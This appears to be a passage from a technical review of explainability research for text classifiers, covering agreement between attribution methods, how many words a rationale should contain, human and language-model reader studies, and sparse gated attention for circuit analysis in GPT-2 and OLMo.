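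For two methods that each select k words and have o of them in common, agreement is k/(2k − o). It is 0.5 when they share nothing and 1 when they select the same words. It also rises with k for purely mechanical reasons. Two random selections of k words from a text of n words share k²/n words on average, which makes their agreement roughly 1/(2 − k/n). For a text of 24 words, that gives:

| Words selected | 4 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
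|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by chance | .55 | .59 | .67 | 1 |

In the last column, both methods have to select every word. The same arithmetic produces what Kamp and colleagues call sentence-length bias. At a fixed k, agreement tends to be higher on shorter sentences, because k words are a larger share of them. A count that grows with sentence length can reduce this bias, but a method that selects more words still has an advantage.

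### Six scoring methods on e-SNLI

The experiment used e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI sentence-pair task in which people highlighted the words that explain the correct label. Inputs average 21 tokens (words or parts of words) and range from 5 to 113. Kamp and colleagues kept the test items that at least three annotators had marked. The annotators highlighted 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so a fixed k of 4 matches the average but fits many individual items poorly.

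The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an F1 of .89. Kamp and colleagues trained it from ten random starting points and used the model whose importance scores differed least from those of the others. They then scored the importance of the words with six methods. Two of them, LIME and Partition SHAP, alter the input and observe how the output changes. The other four use gradients. Vanilla Gradient takes the gradient at the input, while Integrated Gradient accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. GradientXInput and Integrated GradientXInput multiply these gradients by the word vectors.

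With a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other far more than any other pair of methods did, especially when k was small. The pairs that included GradientXInput or Integrated Gradient agreed least. Kamp and colleagues then set the number of words by counting the peaks in each method's importance scores. Partition SHAP averaged 4.5 words and Integrated Gradient 7.3. They describe these averages as close to the human one, which is fair for Partition SHAP, but Integrated Gradient's rationales were almost twice as long as the human ones.

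Only GradientXInput and Integrated Gradient gained much from the change. The table shows how much higher their agreement with the other methods was under the peak rule than at each fixed k:

| Fixed k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientXInput | +.10 | +.08 | +.05 | +.02 | +.01 |
| Integrated Gradient | +.01 | +.04 | +.02 | +.01 | .00 |

There was no improvement above k = 5. According to the caption, the figures are summed over pairs of methods, so the gain for a typical pair would be even smaller.

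These gains are hard to separate from the effect of length. GradientXInput averaged 6.8 peaks, so the comparison at k = 4 is between selections of nearly seven words and selections of four. The longer selections would raise agreement by about .03 even if every method picked its words at random, according to the chance formula adapted to selections of unequal size. A fixed k of 7 would be the fair comparison for these two methods, and the peak rule showed no gain over it.

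The counts are also close to what random scores would produce. If the scores are independent and symmetric around their average, a word scores higher than both its neighbors and the average with a probability of 7/24, or about .29. A text of 24 words would then have six or seven peaks, regardless of its content. Kamp and colleagues report average counts but not whether sentences with more human highlights also had more peaks. Such a correlation would better support the claim that the rule responds to the amount of evidence in a text.

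The results still support a modest use of the rule when no human annotations are available. A guess of k = 1 or 2 would have been too low for GradientXInput, and counting peaks avoids that mistake. Showing a fixed percentage of each text might avoid it equally well, but Kamp and colleagues did not make that comparison. The rule adds at most .02 if one already knows that people mark about four words.

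### Comparing phrases instead of words

Two scoring methods can select different words from the same part of a sentence. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined this with the same data, classifier and scoring methods. They looked at nearly 2,000 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that four of the methods had all picked out with k = 4. Vanilla Gradient selected the noun in 99% of them, and in about half of those cases GradientXInput selected the article.

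They therefore divided each sentence into short grammatical phrases, on average 15 phrases for 24 tokens, and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected word. With the peak rule, average agreement between methods was .61 for words and .69 for phrases. Random selections scored .54 and .57, so agreement seemed to be further above chance for phrases (.12) than for words (.07).

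However, those random selections used a fixed k of 4, while the peak rule usually selected more. Kamp and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they shuffled each method's scores within the sentence, applied the peak rule to the shuffled scores and measured agreement with the original selection. Shuffling keeps the values of the scores but removes their connection to the words. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled scores was about .58 for words and .66 for phrases. The margin over chance is about .03 in both cases, which suggests that agreement is higher for phrases mainly because they are easier to match by chance.

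Agreement on a phrase also matters less to a reader than to a researcher comparing methods. Two rationales count as agreeing if one shows "the" and the other shows "ships" from the same phrase, but only "ships" is informative to the reader.

### A stricter threshold

The shuffling test exposed a fault in the original rule. Integrated Gradient's scores agreed less with every other method's scores than with a shuffled version of themselves, and GradientXInput's results were only slightly better.

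Negative scores, which mark words that count against the predicted category, are part of the problem because they lower the average that peaks have to exceed. If "and" in the seven-word phrase scored −3 instead of 0.2, the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.53. Weak peaks elsewhere could enter the rationale even though the evidence for them had not changed. Kamp and colleagues' refined rule compares each peak with the average of only the positive scores, which would be 1.12 in this example.

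The next table shows the average number of words under each rule, the range of word-level agreement with the other five methods, and the agreement with the method's own shuffled scores:

| Method | Original: words | Others | Shuffled | Refined: words | Others | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | .56–.78 | .56 | 3.3 | .55–.81 | .55 |
| LIME | 5.3 | .57–.78 | .57 | 3.6 | .55–.81 | .55 |
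| Vanilla Gradient | 4.6 | .58–.68 | .56 | 4.6 | .58–.68 | .56 |
| GradientXInput | 6.8 | .56–.60 | .59 | 3.5 | .55–.58 | .55 |
| Integrated Gradient | 7.3 | .58–.59 | .60 | 3.5 | .55–.58 | .55 |
| Integrated GradientXInput | 5.7 | .58–.64 | .58 | 3.8 | .57–.65 | .55 |

The refined rule brings all six counts close to the human average of 4, and no method now falls below its shuffled baseline. For several methods, though, the lowest agreement equals the baseline to two decimals. GradientXInput and Integrated Gradient agreed slightly less with the other methods than before, but the baseline fell further because the rationales were shorter.

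The figures for the original rule also contradict the claim in the 2023 abstract that dynamic counts remove the advantage of Vanilla Gradient and the two methods that alter the input. LIME and Partition SHAP still had an agreement of .78 with each other, while Integrated Gradient's agreement with any other method was at most .59.

The refined threshold depends more on human annotations than the original one. Kamp and colleagues tried twelve thresholds, based on averages, medians and standard deviations, shortlisted the three whose counts came closest to the human 4 ± 3, and chose the one that passed the shuffling test. The match with the human average on e-SNLI is therefore partly a result of the selection, and it gives little evidence of whether the same threshold would suit a task where people mark more or fewer words.

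### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

In the 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between methods as evidence that the classifier used the words those methods select. They argue that a finding is more likely to be correct if different procedures confirm it, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. They suspect GradientXInput and Integrated Gradient for this reason. They also warn that some methods may agree because of how they work. LIME and Partition SHAP, the pair with the highest agreement, both alter the input, so they could share the same errors.

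Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested the idea on artificial data, where it is clear what an unbiased method should do. They trained BERT and a newer variant, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas, with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, each position should receive the highest score equally often over many inputs. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favored was also the most biased, which supports treating outlier methods with suspicion.

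But in five of the six combinations that outlier was Vanilla Gradient, which had agreed comparatively well with the other methods on e-SNLI. On a real task of recognizing sentences about cause and effect, the outlier for causal texts was Integrated Gradient with BERT and Partition SHAP with ModernBERT. A method's agreement with others on one task and classifier is evidently a poor predictor of its reliability on another.

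The usual faithfulness tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not reveal the bias. On the random data, both were close to zero for every method because the classifier's output hardly depended on any of the words. *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, Kamp's doctoral thesis of September 2026, treats all such explanations as approximations of a true explanation that may remain hidden.

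### The human average on other tasks

Both evaluations of the peak rule used e-SNLI and DistilBERT. The 2025 study of bias used the same six scoring methods on other tasks, but looked only at the highest-scoring word. Success on e-SNLI may not carry over to other tasks, because the share of a text that people mark varies widely between them. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp and colleagues give averages of 21% for e-SNLI, 41% for identifying arguments and 7% for detecting names of people, places and organizations. The peak rule would probably select too few words for arguments, where the evidence consists of long unbroken passages, and too many for names.

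*Learning to Explain* (2026) still sets k to the average rationale length in each dataset, as *ERASER* did. Its averages are 3 words for film-review snippets, 9 for hate speech and 15 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. These averages depend on how the researchers collected the rationales. A language model wrote the film-review rationales that average 3 words, and people checked them. Kamp and colleagues derived their film-review rationales from sentiment ratings of individual phrases in a closely related dataset. Their rationales cover 46% of the text, or about nine words of a typical snippet.

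## How much text readers need to predict the model's decision

Human annotations mark the words people regard as evidence, but they don't measure how many words a reader needs to predict a classifier's decision. Many select-then-predict models are designed to favor short rationales, on the assumption that these are easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* by showing people rationales of five lengths and asking them to guess the model's label.

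### A selector with a set length

For the experiment, Shen and colleagues built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that shows whatever share of the text the designer chooses. Both of its networks are based on BERT. Training minimizes

prediction error + λ₁ × (|m(2) − m(1)| + … + |m(n) − m(n−1)|) + λ₂ × (distance from the target length)

where m(i) is the mask value of word i. The λ₁ term favors phrases, as Lei and colleagues' penalty on switches does. To measure the distance from a target of k words, LimitedInk sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by k ones. With k = 2, the mask 0.9, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9. This differs from 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 by a total of 0.6.

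Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, the most accurate version kept half the text and reached an F1 of .90, compared with .91 for a classifier that read the full text and .79 to .84 for three earlier selectors. It selected 50% of the words that human annotators had marked, about as many as a random half of the text would have contained.

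### The experiment with readers

The experiment used 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Each review had ten versions, a LimitedInk rationale and a random selection at each of five lengths. The random selections matched LimitedInk's rationales in the number of words and, on average, in the number of separate passages, so comparing the two separates the benefit of well-chosen words from that of seeing more text.

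Crowdworkers saw only the selected words. Ellipses of random length replaced the rest, so the workers couldn't tell how long the review was. They guessed whether it was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Shen and colleagues divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and gave each group a different version of each review, so that nobody could piece a review together by seeing it twice. Of these workers, 110 took part, completing 1,169 of 1,400 planned assignments. Each assignment contained five reviews, one at each length, which gives roughly 585 guesses for each combination of length and method.

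When workers saw only 10% of the text, LimitedInk's rationales were no better than random words for predicting the model's label. Workers matched the label 61% of the time with the rationales and 63% with random words. The gap is smaller than its standard error of almost three points, so it doesn't show that LimitedInk was worse.

Shen and colleagues do report a significant difference at this length (p = .02), but their test compares the average label that workers chose (1 for positive, 2 for negative), not how often they were right. The test also seems to include other answers, because the reported standard deviations of .71 and .54 are impossible with only those two values. The extra answers may come from the form's third option, which was for a text that appeared to be empty.

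LimitedInk did better at greater lengths. The table gives the F1 of the workers' guesses, measured against the model's labels:

| Share of text shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative reviews, random | Positive reviews, LimitedInk | Positive reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | .67 | .64 | .74 | .71 |
| 30% | .75 | .66 | .79 | .75 |
| 40% | .80 | .70 | .81 | .71 |
| 50% | .78 | .70 | .85 | .79 |

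The rationales mainly helped workers recognize negative reviews. With random words, workers identified only 57% to 63% of these, even when they saw half the text. With LimitedInk, they identified 76% to 78% once they saw at least 30% of the text. For positive reviews, workers did equally well with both methods, identifying 78% when they saw 30% of the text and 84% when they saw 50%. Workers may have tended to guess "positive" when they were unsure, in which case well-chosen words would have helped most on negative reviews, where that guess was wrong.

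Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more text levels off at about 40% of a review, well above the 10% to 30% that earlier studies of the same dataset usually showed. The exact percentage is uncertain because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, and the differences in accuracy between 30%, 40% and 50% are not much larger. Nobody saw more than half of a review, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the full text.

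### Short rationales and poor rationales

The result at 10% could mean that readers need more text or that LimitedInk selected the wrong words. Other evidence suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. In Treviso and Martins' human test, people recovered the classifier's prediction for about 89% of film reviews from the five words that sparse attention weighted most heavily. Even in a 300-word review, 10% is 30 words. The two studies used different reviews, classifiers and readers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that 10% is always too little.

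LimitedInk used a separate model for each length, so the 10% and 40% rationales also explain the decisions of different models. Part of the improvement could come from the 40% model, which may have learned to select better words. Showing readers the top 10% and top 40% of words from one model's ranking would separate this effect from the effect of length.

The model had classified every review in the experiment correctly, so workers could predict its decisions by judging the reviews themselves. The results show how much text people need to recognize a reviewer's opinion, but give little evidence about whether workers learned anything about the model from the rationales. Hase and Bansal included many of the model's mistakes in their simulation test for this reason.

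Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a short rationale is useful. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a selector that considers each word independently keeps "life affirming" but drops the "not" before it, so the shortened text suggests the opposite opinion. Sparse attention doesn't prevent such omissions. In Guerreiro and Martins' experiments, sparsemax kept an average of only 2% of each IMDB review.

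### What the experiment leaves open about variable length

Every rationale in the experiment contained a fixed share of its text, so Shen and colleagues did not test dynamic selection. For future work, they suggest first finding a way to measure how well people understand a rationale, and then training models to choose a suitable length for each text.

The average results don't show how much could be gained by varying the length of the justification. Suppose readers need 10% of the text for half the reviews and 50% for the other half. Dynamic selection could then show enough of every review at an average of 30%, while a fixed share would have to be 50%. But if readers needed about 40% of every review, the averages might look much the same, and varying the length would have no advantage.

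Shen and colleagues report only averages over all the reviews, but their data could help distinguish these cases, since workers saw every review at every length. A researcher could find the shortest length at which most workers guessed each review correctly, then check how much that length varies between reviews. Each version of a review received only about six guesses, so some of the variation would be due to chance. A fair test would choose the lengths using some workers' guesses and measure success using other workers' guesses.

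### The argument for brevity

Treviso and Martins argue that explanations should be short because long ones burden readers and communication succeeds less often when rationales grow too long. They also cite Miller (2017), whose *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys research on how people explain things to each other. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually select one or two. For example, a short story about a fatal car accident involved more than 30 causes, but people would mention only a few.

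Miller describes experiments that support this preference. In one, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to a combination of three separate causes. In another, participants predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When they also received irrelevant information about him, they made less extreme predictions, apparently because they assumed it mattered. Unnecessary words in a rationale could similarly make readers less sure of a prediction that the important words would have made clear.

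However, people who prefer explanations with few causes may not prefer ones with few words. "Not life affirming" gives one reason but needs all three words. Miller also cites the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. This rule is a better argument for letting rationales vary in length than for making them all short.

Miller's survey also includes evidence against leaving too much out. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that differed in accuracy and completeness. Participants liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. The most accurate and complete explanations gave people the best understanding of the system but took more effort. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers to be complete without overwhelming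 the user.

Two experiments with people measured the effort directly, using explanations made of lines of rules instead of highlighted words. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied but had much less effect on their accuracy. The follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found that greater length added around 10 seconds to response times, while new concepts added around 20. The effect of the number of lines was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas tested. These results suggest that a few extra familiar words would slow a reader down but probably not reduce their understanding much.

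### User studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies with people provide some support for brevity, but none tests whether length affects how well readers predict a text classifier. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) asked people to compare explanations of a scheduling decision, with length measured as the number of participants' preferences cited. People favored explanations citing two preferences over those citing three (Cramér's V = .28, where 0 means no effect), and favored two over four much more strongly (V of about .6). This shows which explanations people liked, but they could like a short explanation that leaves them worse at predicting the system.

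*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations from a system that detects fake reviews. Participants wanted the word highlighting to be more selective and less visually distracting, which supports shorter rationales. But they also wanted notes on why the highlighted words mattered, which choosing a better length would not provide.

### When language models act as readers

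Several studies from 2026 use language models as readers, which makes it cheaper to compare many kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth's test, in which one model predicts another's answer to a second question, also includes the length of each explanation. The next table shows results for explanations of Llama-3-8B's answers. The gains are increases in exact matches, in percentage points, and the word counts include standard phrases such as "The model mainly relies on":

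| Explanation | Average words | Gain with GPT-5-mini as reader | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | 10 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Most influential sentence | 36 | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Influential sentence and word | 45 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | 31 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 26 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 31 | 24.0 | 17.9 |

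The length of these explanations had little to do with how much they helped. The rewritten evidence and the step-by-step reasoning both average 31 words, but one hardly helped and the other helped more than any other explanation. Adding the most influential word to the most influential sentence made the explanation longer and roughly halved the gain with GPT-5-mini. The gain with DeepSeek-R1 stayed the same, so the extra word may have been a problem only for GPT-5-mini.

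Much of the benefit may come from the passage content that the explanations reveal. Hong and Roth describe the reader as having the passage, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the reader never saw the passage, an influential sentence would help partly by revealing some of it. Even randomly chosen sentences raised GPT-5-mini's score by 4.5 points. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of two other models' answers, by 16 and 20 points, so a lot of what it conveyed wasn't specific to Llama.

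*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also found no clear relationship between the length of written explanations and how much they helped language models perform a task. The models' own explanations were often longer than those written by people or by other models, but they generally didn't work better. The study did not vary length while keeping the content the same, and it calls for more controlled experiments.

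Language models may also be poor stand-ins for human readers in tests of how much text a reader needs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's output on new texts. Some first saw examples with word importance scores or written explanations. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% without any examples or explanations, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes by doing the task themselves.

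Explanations changed these predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models relied mainly on what they had already learned about the task, and the models gave the correct label almost every time on IMDB. A five-word rationale and a twenty-word one could get nearly the same score in such a test, even if people would find one much more useful. The readers in Shen and colleagues' experiment saw only the rationale, so they could not ignore it.

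## Sparse attention in pretrained language models

The classifiers that Treviso and Martins trained had a single attention component, which gave each text one list of weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and in every head each position has its own list of weights over all positions. A 20-token text has 20 weights in one of Treviso and Martins' classifiers and 20 × 20 × 144 = 57,600 in BERT. Each weight in BERT links two positions, so setting most of them to zero still does not produce a list of words.

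### Turning links into words

Suppose BERT classifies "not very good" using the final vector of a special token placed before the text. In one head, the special token, "not" and "very" each put all their attention weight on "good", and "good" puts all of its weight on "not". If the rationale is taken from the special token's weights, it contains only "good". If the weights are averaged over all four positions, "good" gets 0.75 and "not" gets 0.25, so the rationale contains both words.

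*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, describes both rules and applies them to one chosen head in one chosen layer. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most researchers who train BERT's attention use the special token's weights but disagree about which heads and layers to include. *Learning to Explain* avoids a fixed rule by training a small network on human rationales to convert attention patterns into word scores. This should make its rationales more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

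Herrewijnen and colleagues also trained BERT classifiers to attend either to words that people had marked or to randomly chosen words. Training with the random words often improved classification about as much as training with the marked ones. The changes in attention did not show up in explanations from SHAP, which estimates importance by altering the input. This suggests that a transformer's attention can move to other words while its decisions still depend on the same ones. These models used ordinary softmax attention, but sparse attention could have the same problem.

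Sparse attention works in transformer classifiers. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested 1.5-entmax and sparsemax in a two-layer transformer on four classification tasks with health records. Between 98.3% and 99.5% of the weights in the last layer were exactly zero, and the sparse versions sometimes predicted slightly worse than softmax. The comparison measured prediction and sparsity, so it doesn't show whether the remaining nonzero weights explain the predictions. Both functions give every position at least one nonzero weight in every head, so across a whole record these weights could still point to most of the entries.

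### A gate on every link

Draye, Lei and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025, revised 2026), removed links from two language models that already worked well: GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with seven billion. They continued training each model with a gate on every link, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

link from i to j = gate(i, j) × softmax weight(i, j)

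A head computes the softmax weight from the dot product of two vectors, a query at position i and a key at position j. The same dot product determines how likely the gate is to open:

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−dot product))

A dot product of −4 gives a probability of 2%, 0 gives 50% and 4 gives 98%. During training, the model draws each gate at random with this probability. It uses the resulting 0 or 1 to make its prediction but calculates the gradient with a smooth approximation. The method therefore uses the random sampling that sparsemax avoids.

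Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of open gates. Training makes this number as small as possible while keeping the language-modeling loss at or below a target. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. To enforce the target, Draye and colleagues use a multiplier, λ, in the quantity

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target)

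Training alternates between adjusting the network to reduce this quantity and adjusting λ to increase it. If the loss is above the target, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and prediction errors are weighted more heavily. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and closing gates matters more relative to reducing prediction errors.

Suppose closing ten gates would raise the loss by 0.001. At λ = 5,000, this adds 5 to the second term and takes 10 off the first, so training closes the gates. At λ = 20,000, it adds 20 to the second term, so the gates stay open. The pressure towards sparsity therefore grows until predictions start to get worse, without anyone setting its strength.

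Bastings and colleagues also adjusted a multiplier during training, but they set a target for the share of selected words, whereas Draye and colleagues set a target for accuracy and let training determine the number of links. A looser accuracy target allows training to close more gates, so the designer still influences that number.

### How the gates differ from sparsemax

Gated weights can add up to less than 1, whereas sparsemax weights always add up to 1. If softmax gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first gate is open, the head uses 0.5, 0 and 0. If all three gates are closed, the head contributes nothing to the attending position. That position still keeps its own vector, because a transformer layer adds the output of its heads to the existing vector.

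In the original GPT-2, the heads in later layers put much of their attention on a special token at the start of the text. Since softmax weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. In the gated version, attention to this token almost disappeared from the later layers.

A position with a closed gate can still affect the weights of other positions, because softmax divides by a sum over all positions, including those with closed gates. In the example, if the second position's score rises enough to double its softmax weight relative to the other two, the first position's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38, even if the second gate stays closed. Under sparsemax, a position that stays outside the support has no effect on the other weights.

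Unlike sparsemax, the gates also depend on the overall level of the scores, so adding 4 to every dot product would open many more gates.

### How many links remained

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one processor | 7 days | 14 days |

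Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses, which were slightly higher than the original losses. At the targets, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 2% lower for GPT-2 and 4% lower for OLMo, in relative terms. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

In a preliminary test on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 0.4% of its attention links. It found a fact hidden in the text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with ordinary attention.

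In a small model trained to add two-digit numbers, the attention links vary with what each sum requires. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits that have to be added. In the second layer, the model attends to the carried digit only in sums that have one. An ordinary transformer solved the same sums with attention spread over nearly all the positions.

### Activation patching and the copying example

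Few links make a network easier to inspect, but they don't show which parts produce a particular output. Draye and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, sets of components that together account for a behavior. They used activation patching, which replaces the output of one component and measures the effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that counts Draye among its authors, define the importance of a component as

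importance = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's output replaced)

where M measures performance, for example how much higher the model scores the correct next token than a wrong one. Applying the same procedure to a single connection between components is called path patching.

In the copying example, GPT-2 receives "AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZS, AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZ" and should continue with "S". The test works as follows, with invented scores:

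1. Run the model on this prompt and record its preference for "S" over a wrong letter, say 4.0.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that leads to the wrong letter, and store the output of every head.
3. Return to the first prompt and replace the output of one head with its stored output. If the preference falls to 1.0, that head's importance is 3.0. If it falls only to 3.9, the importance is 0.1.
4. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads.
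5. Keep only the top-ranked heads, fix the output of the others at zero or at an average value, and find the smallest number of heads that preserves 90% of the preference (3.6 here).

The sparse version of GPT-2 needed nine heads, compared with 61 in the original. In those nine heads, each position attended to one earlier position, always the same distance back. The final "Z" can thus retrieve "S", the letter that followed the first "Z". Researchers call heads that copy in this way induction heads.

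This is stronger evidence than the attention weights alone, because it comes from intervening in the network. The last step resembles a sufficiency test, with heads in place of words. It has a similar weakness, since fixing most of the heads puts the network in a state that never occurred during training.

Draye and colleagues repeated the test on other tasks, such as choosing the correct name from two or completing "from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals.

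Some of the reduction in links is expected, because a closed link cannot be part of a circuit. Post-training left about one link in 450 open in GPT-2 and about one in 230 in OLMo, so the circuits shrank by less than the networks as a whole. The reduction in heads is harder to explain this way because the method removes links, not heads, although a head with no open links contributes nothing and drops out of every circuit.

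### Against a fixed number of links

A simpler way to make attention sparse is to keep only each position's k strongest links in every head. Draye and colleagues give three reasons against this. Imposing this limit on a trained model makes its predictions worse. No value of k works well, because a small one removes necessary links and a large one leaves too many to interpret. Most importantly, a fixed k gives every position in every head the same number of links. Even k = 1 would leave more links than their sparse GPT-2 has, which averages far fewer than one per position in each head.

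They argue this but don't test it, since none of their experiments compares the gates with top-k attention. Aquino-Michaels (2026) reports some relevant measurements in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*. He limited each position in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to its 64 strongest links out of 512. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose only from 11.52 to 11.57. The same limit raised perplexity more in a model with 31 million parameters, from 37.3 to 46.0.

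A fixed limit therefore does not always harm a trained model, but 64 links per position is far more than Draye and colleagues' models kept. In the small model, the 64 strongest links carried all the attention weight in one layer but only 66% in another. A single k thus suits some layers much better than others, which gives some support for a variable count.

The argument that relies on an average of fewer than one link per position applies to GPT-2 but apparently not to OLMo. In GPT-2, a position in a 64-token text can attend to itself and the positions before it, an average of 32.5 positions, and 0.22% of these is 0.07 links. If the percentage also counts links to later positions, which these models never use, the average is 0.14. For OLMo, 0.44% with 512 tokens gives between 1.1 and 2.3 links per position. A top-k version of OLMo with k = 1 or 2 would have a similar total number of links,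 so comparing it with the sparse model would test whether the variable number of links matters.

A fixed total also allows the number of links to vary by position. For example, ranking all the links in a head together and keeping the top 0.22% would leave some positions with several links and most with none. Jain and colleagues similarly ranked all the words in a dataset together. The argument therefore counts against fixing the number of links for each position, but not against fixing the total for the whole text.

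A variable number of links is also easier to justify than a variable number of words. A head can contribute nothing in most positions because other heads contribute there, but a text has only one rationale, which usually needs at least one word.

### Does it matter which links remain?

A smaller circuit could mean that the gates found the important links. It could also mean that a network under a severe limit reorganizes itself to use whichever links it has. Aquino-Michaels found signs of such adaptation. He added gates to the 31-million-parameter model and trained some versions with learned gates and others with random gates that never changed. Lower perplexity is better:

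| | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained together with the gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Model already trained and kept fixed | 37.29 | 46.86 |

Choosing the right links mattered a great deal when the model was frozen, but random gates were almost as good as learned ones when it could be trained. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates likewise shrank from 31.6 to 6.9 points of perplexity as the number of trainable layers rose from zero to eight out of 28.

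Unlike the gates of Draye and colleagues, these gates weakened links instead of cutting them, and the small model predicted much worse with them than without them (its perplexity without gates was 37.32). The results therefore don't show that Draye and colleagues' gates chose links arbitrarily. But Draye and colleagues compare their sparse models with the original ones, and a model retrained with the same number of randomly chosen links would be a more informative comparison. If that model's circuits were just as small, the choice of links would not explain why the sparse models' circuits are simple.

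In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include a control of this kind for a model that matches images with text. Without retraining, they replaced softmax with a mild form of entmax (α = 1.2) in the last attention layer and used the model to label image regions. On one dataset, the overlap with the correct regions rose from 13.4% to 21.8%. A random mask that dropped equally many links left it at 13.4%, so the gain depended on which links entmax removed. Making softmax more concentrated, which produces no exact zeros, raised the overlap to 19.4%, so exact zeros were not essential. In a variant whose attention was already focused on the right regions, entmax lowered the overlap from 45.3% to 42.5%.

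### From a sparse circuit to a rationale

Draye and colleagues use models that predict the next token, and they measure interpretability by the number of components in a circuit. They did not score any links or circuits as word-level justifications of a classification, and they report no sufficiency or comprehensiveness results for selected words and no test with readers. Their results therefore don't show whether gated attention would give better rationales than top-k.

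Such a test would first need a way to get from links to words, for example by starting at the position that produces the prediction and following the open links back through the layers. But even very sparse heads can lead to many words. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so 0.07 to 0.14 links per head make 10 to 20 links per position, or one to two in each layer. If every position had one link to a new position in each layer, the number of positions that could have contributed would double with each layer and reach all 64 after six layers. Real links often lead to the same few positions, so the actual number may be much smaller, but the share of active links does not determine it.

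A rationale that stopped at the last links would be short but might omit a decisive word. Draye and colleagues examined the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 should continue with "small". They used a separately trained network to split the model's activity into features, such as one for large size, and traced how these features influence each other. In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

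All five heads link the final position to the position of "large", so a rationale based on these links would contain only "large". But the answer also depends on "opposite". Draye and colleagues found that features related to opposition helped direct the heads to that position, so the influence of "opposite" had arrived there through earlier steps. Their analysis can recover this influence because it traces features as well as links. A list of attended words would leave out "opposite", just as a rationale containing only "good" leaves out the "not" before it.

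A rationale that is faithful to the sparse model might also misrepresent the original model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, only 40% to 50% were the same. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They consider this unsurprising because their training is meant to reorganize the computation into a simpler form. Someone who needs to justify a decision would therefore have to make it with the sparse model. Even then, Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".
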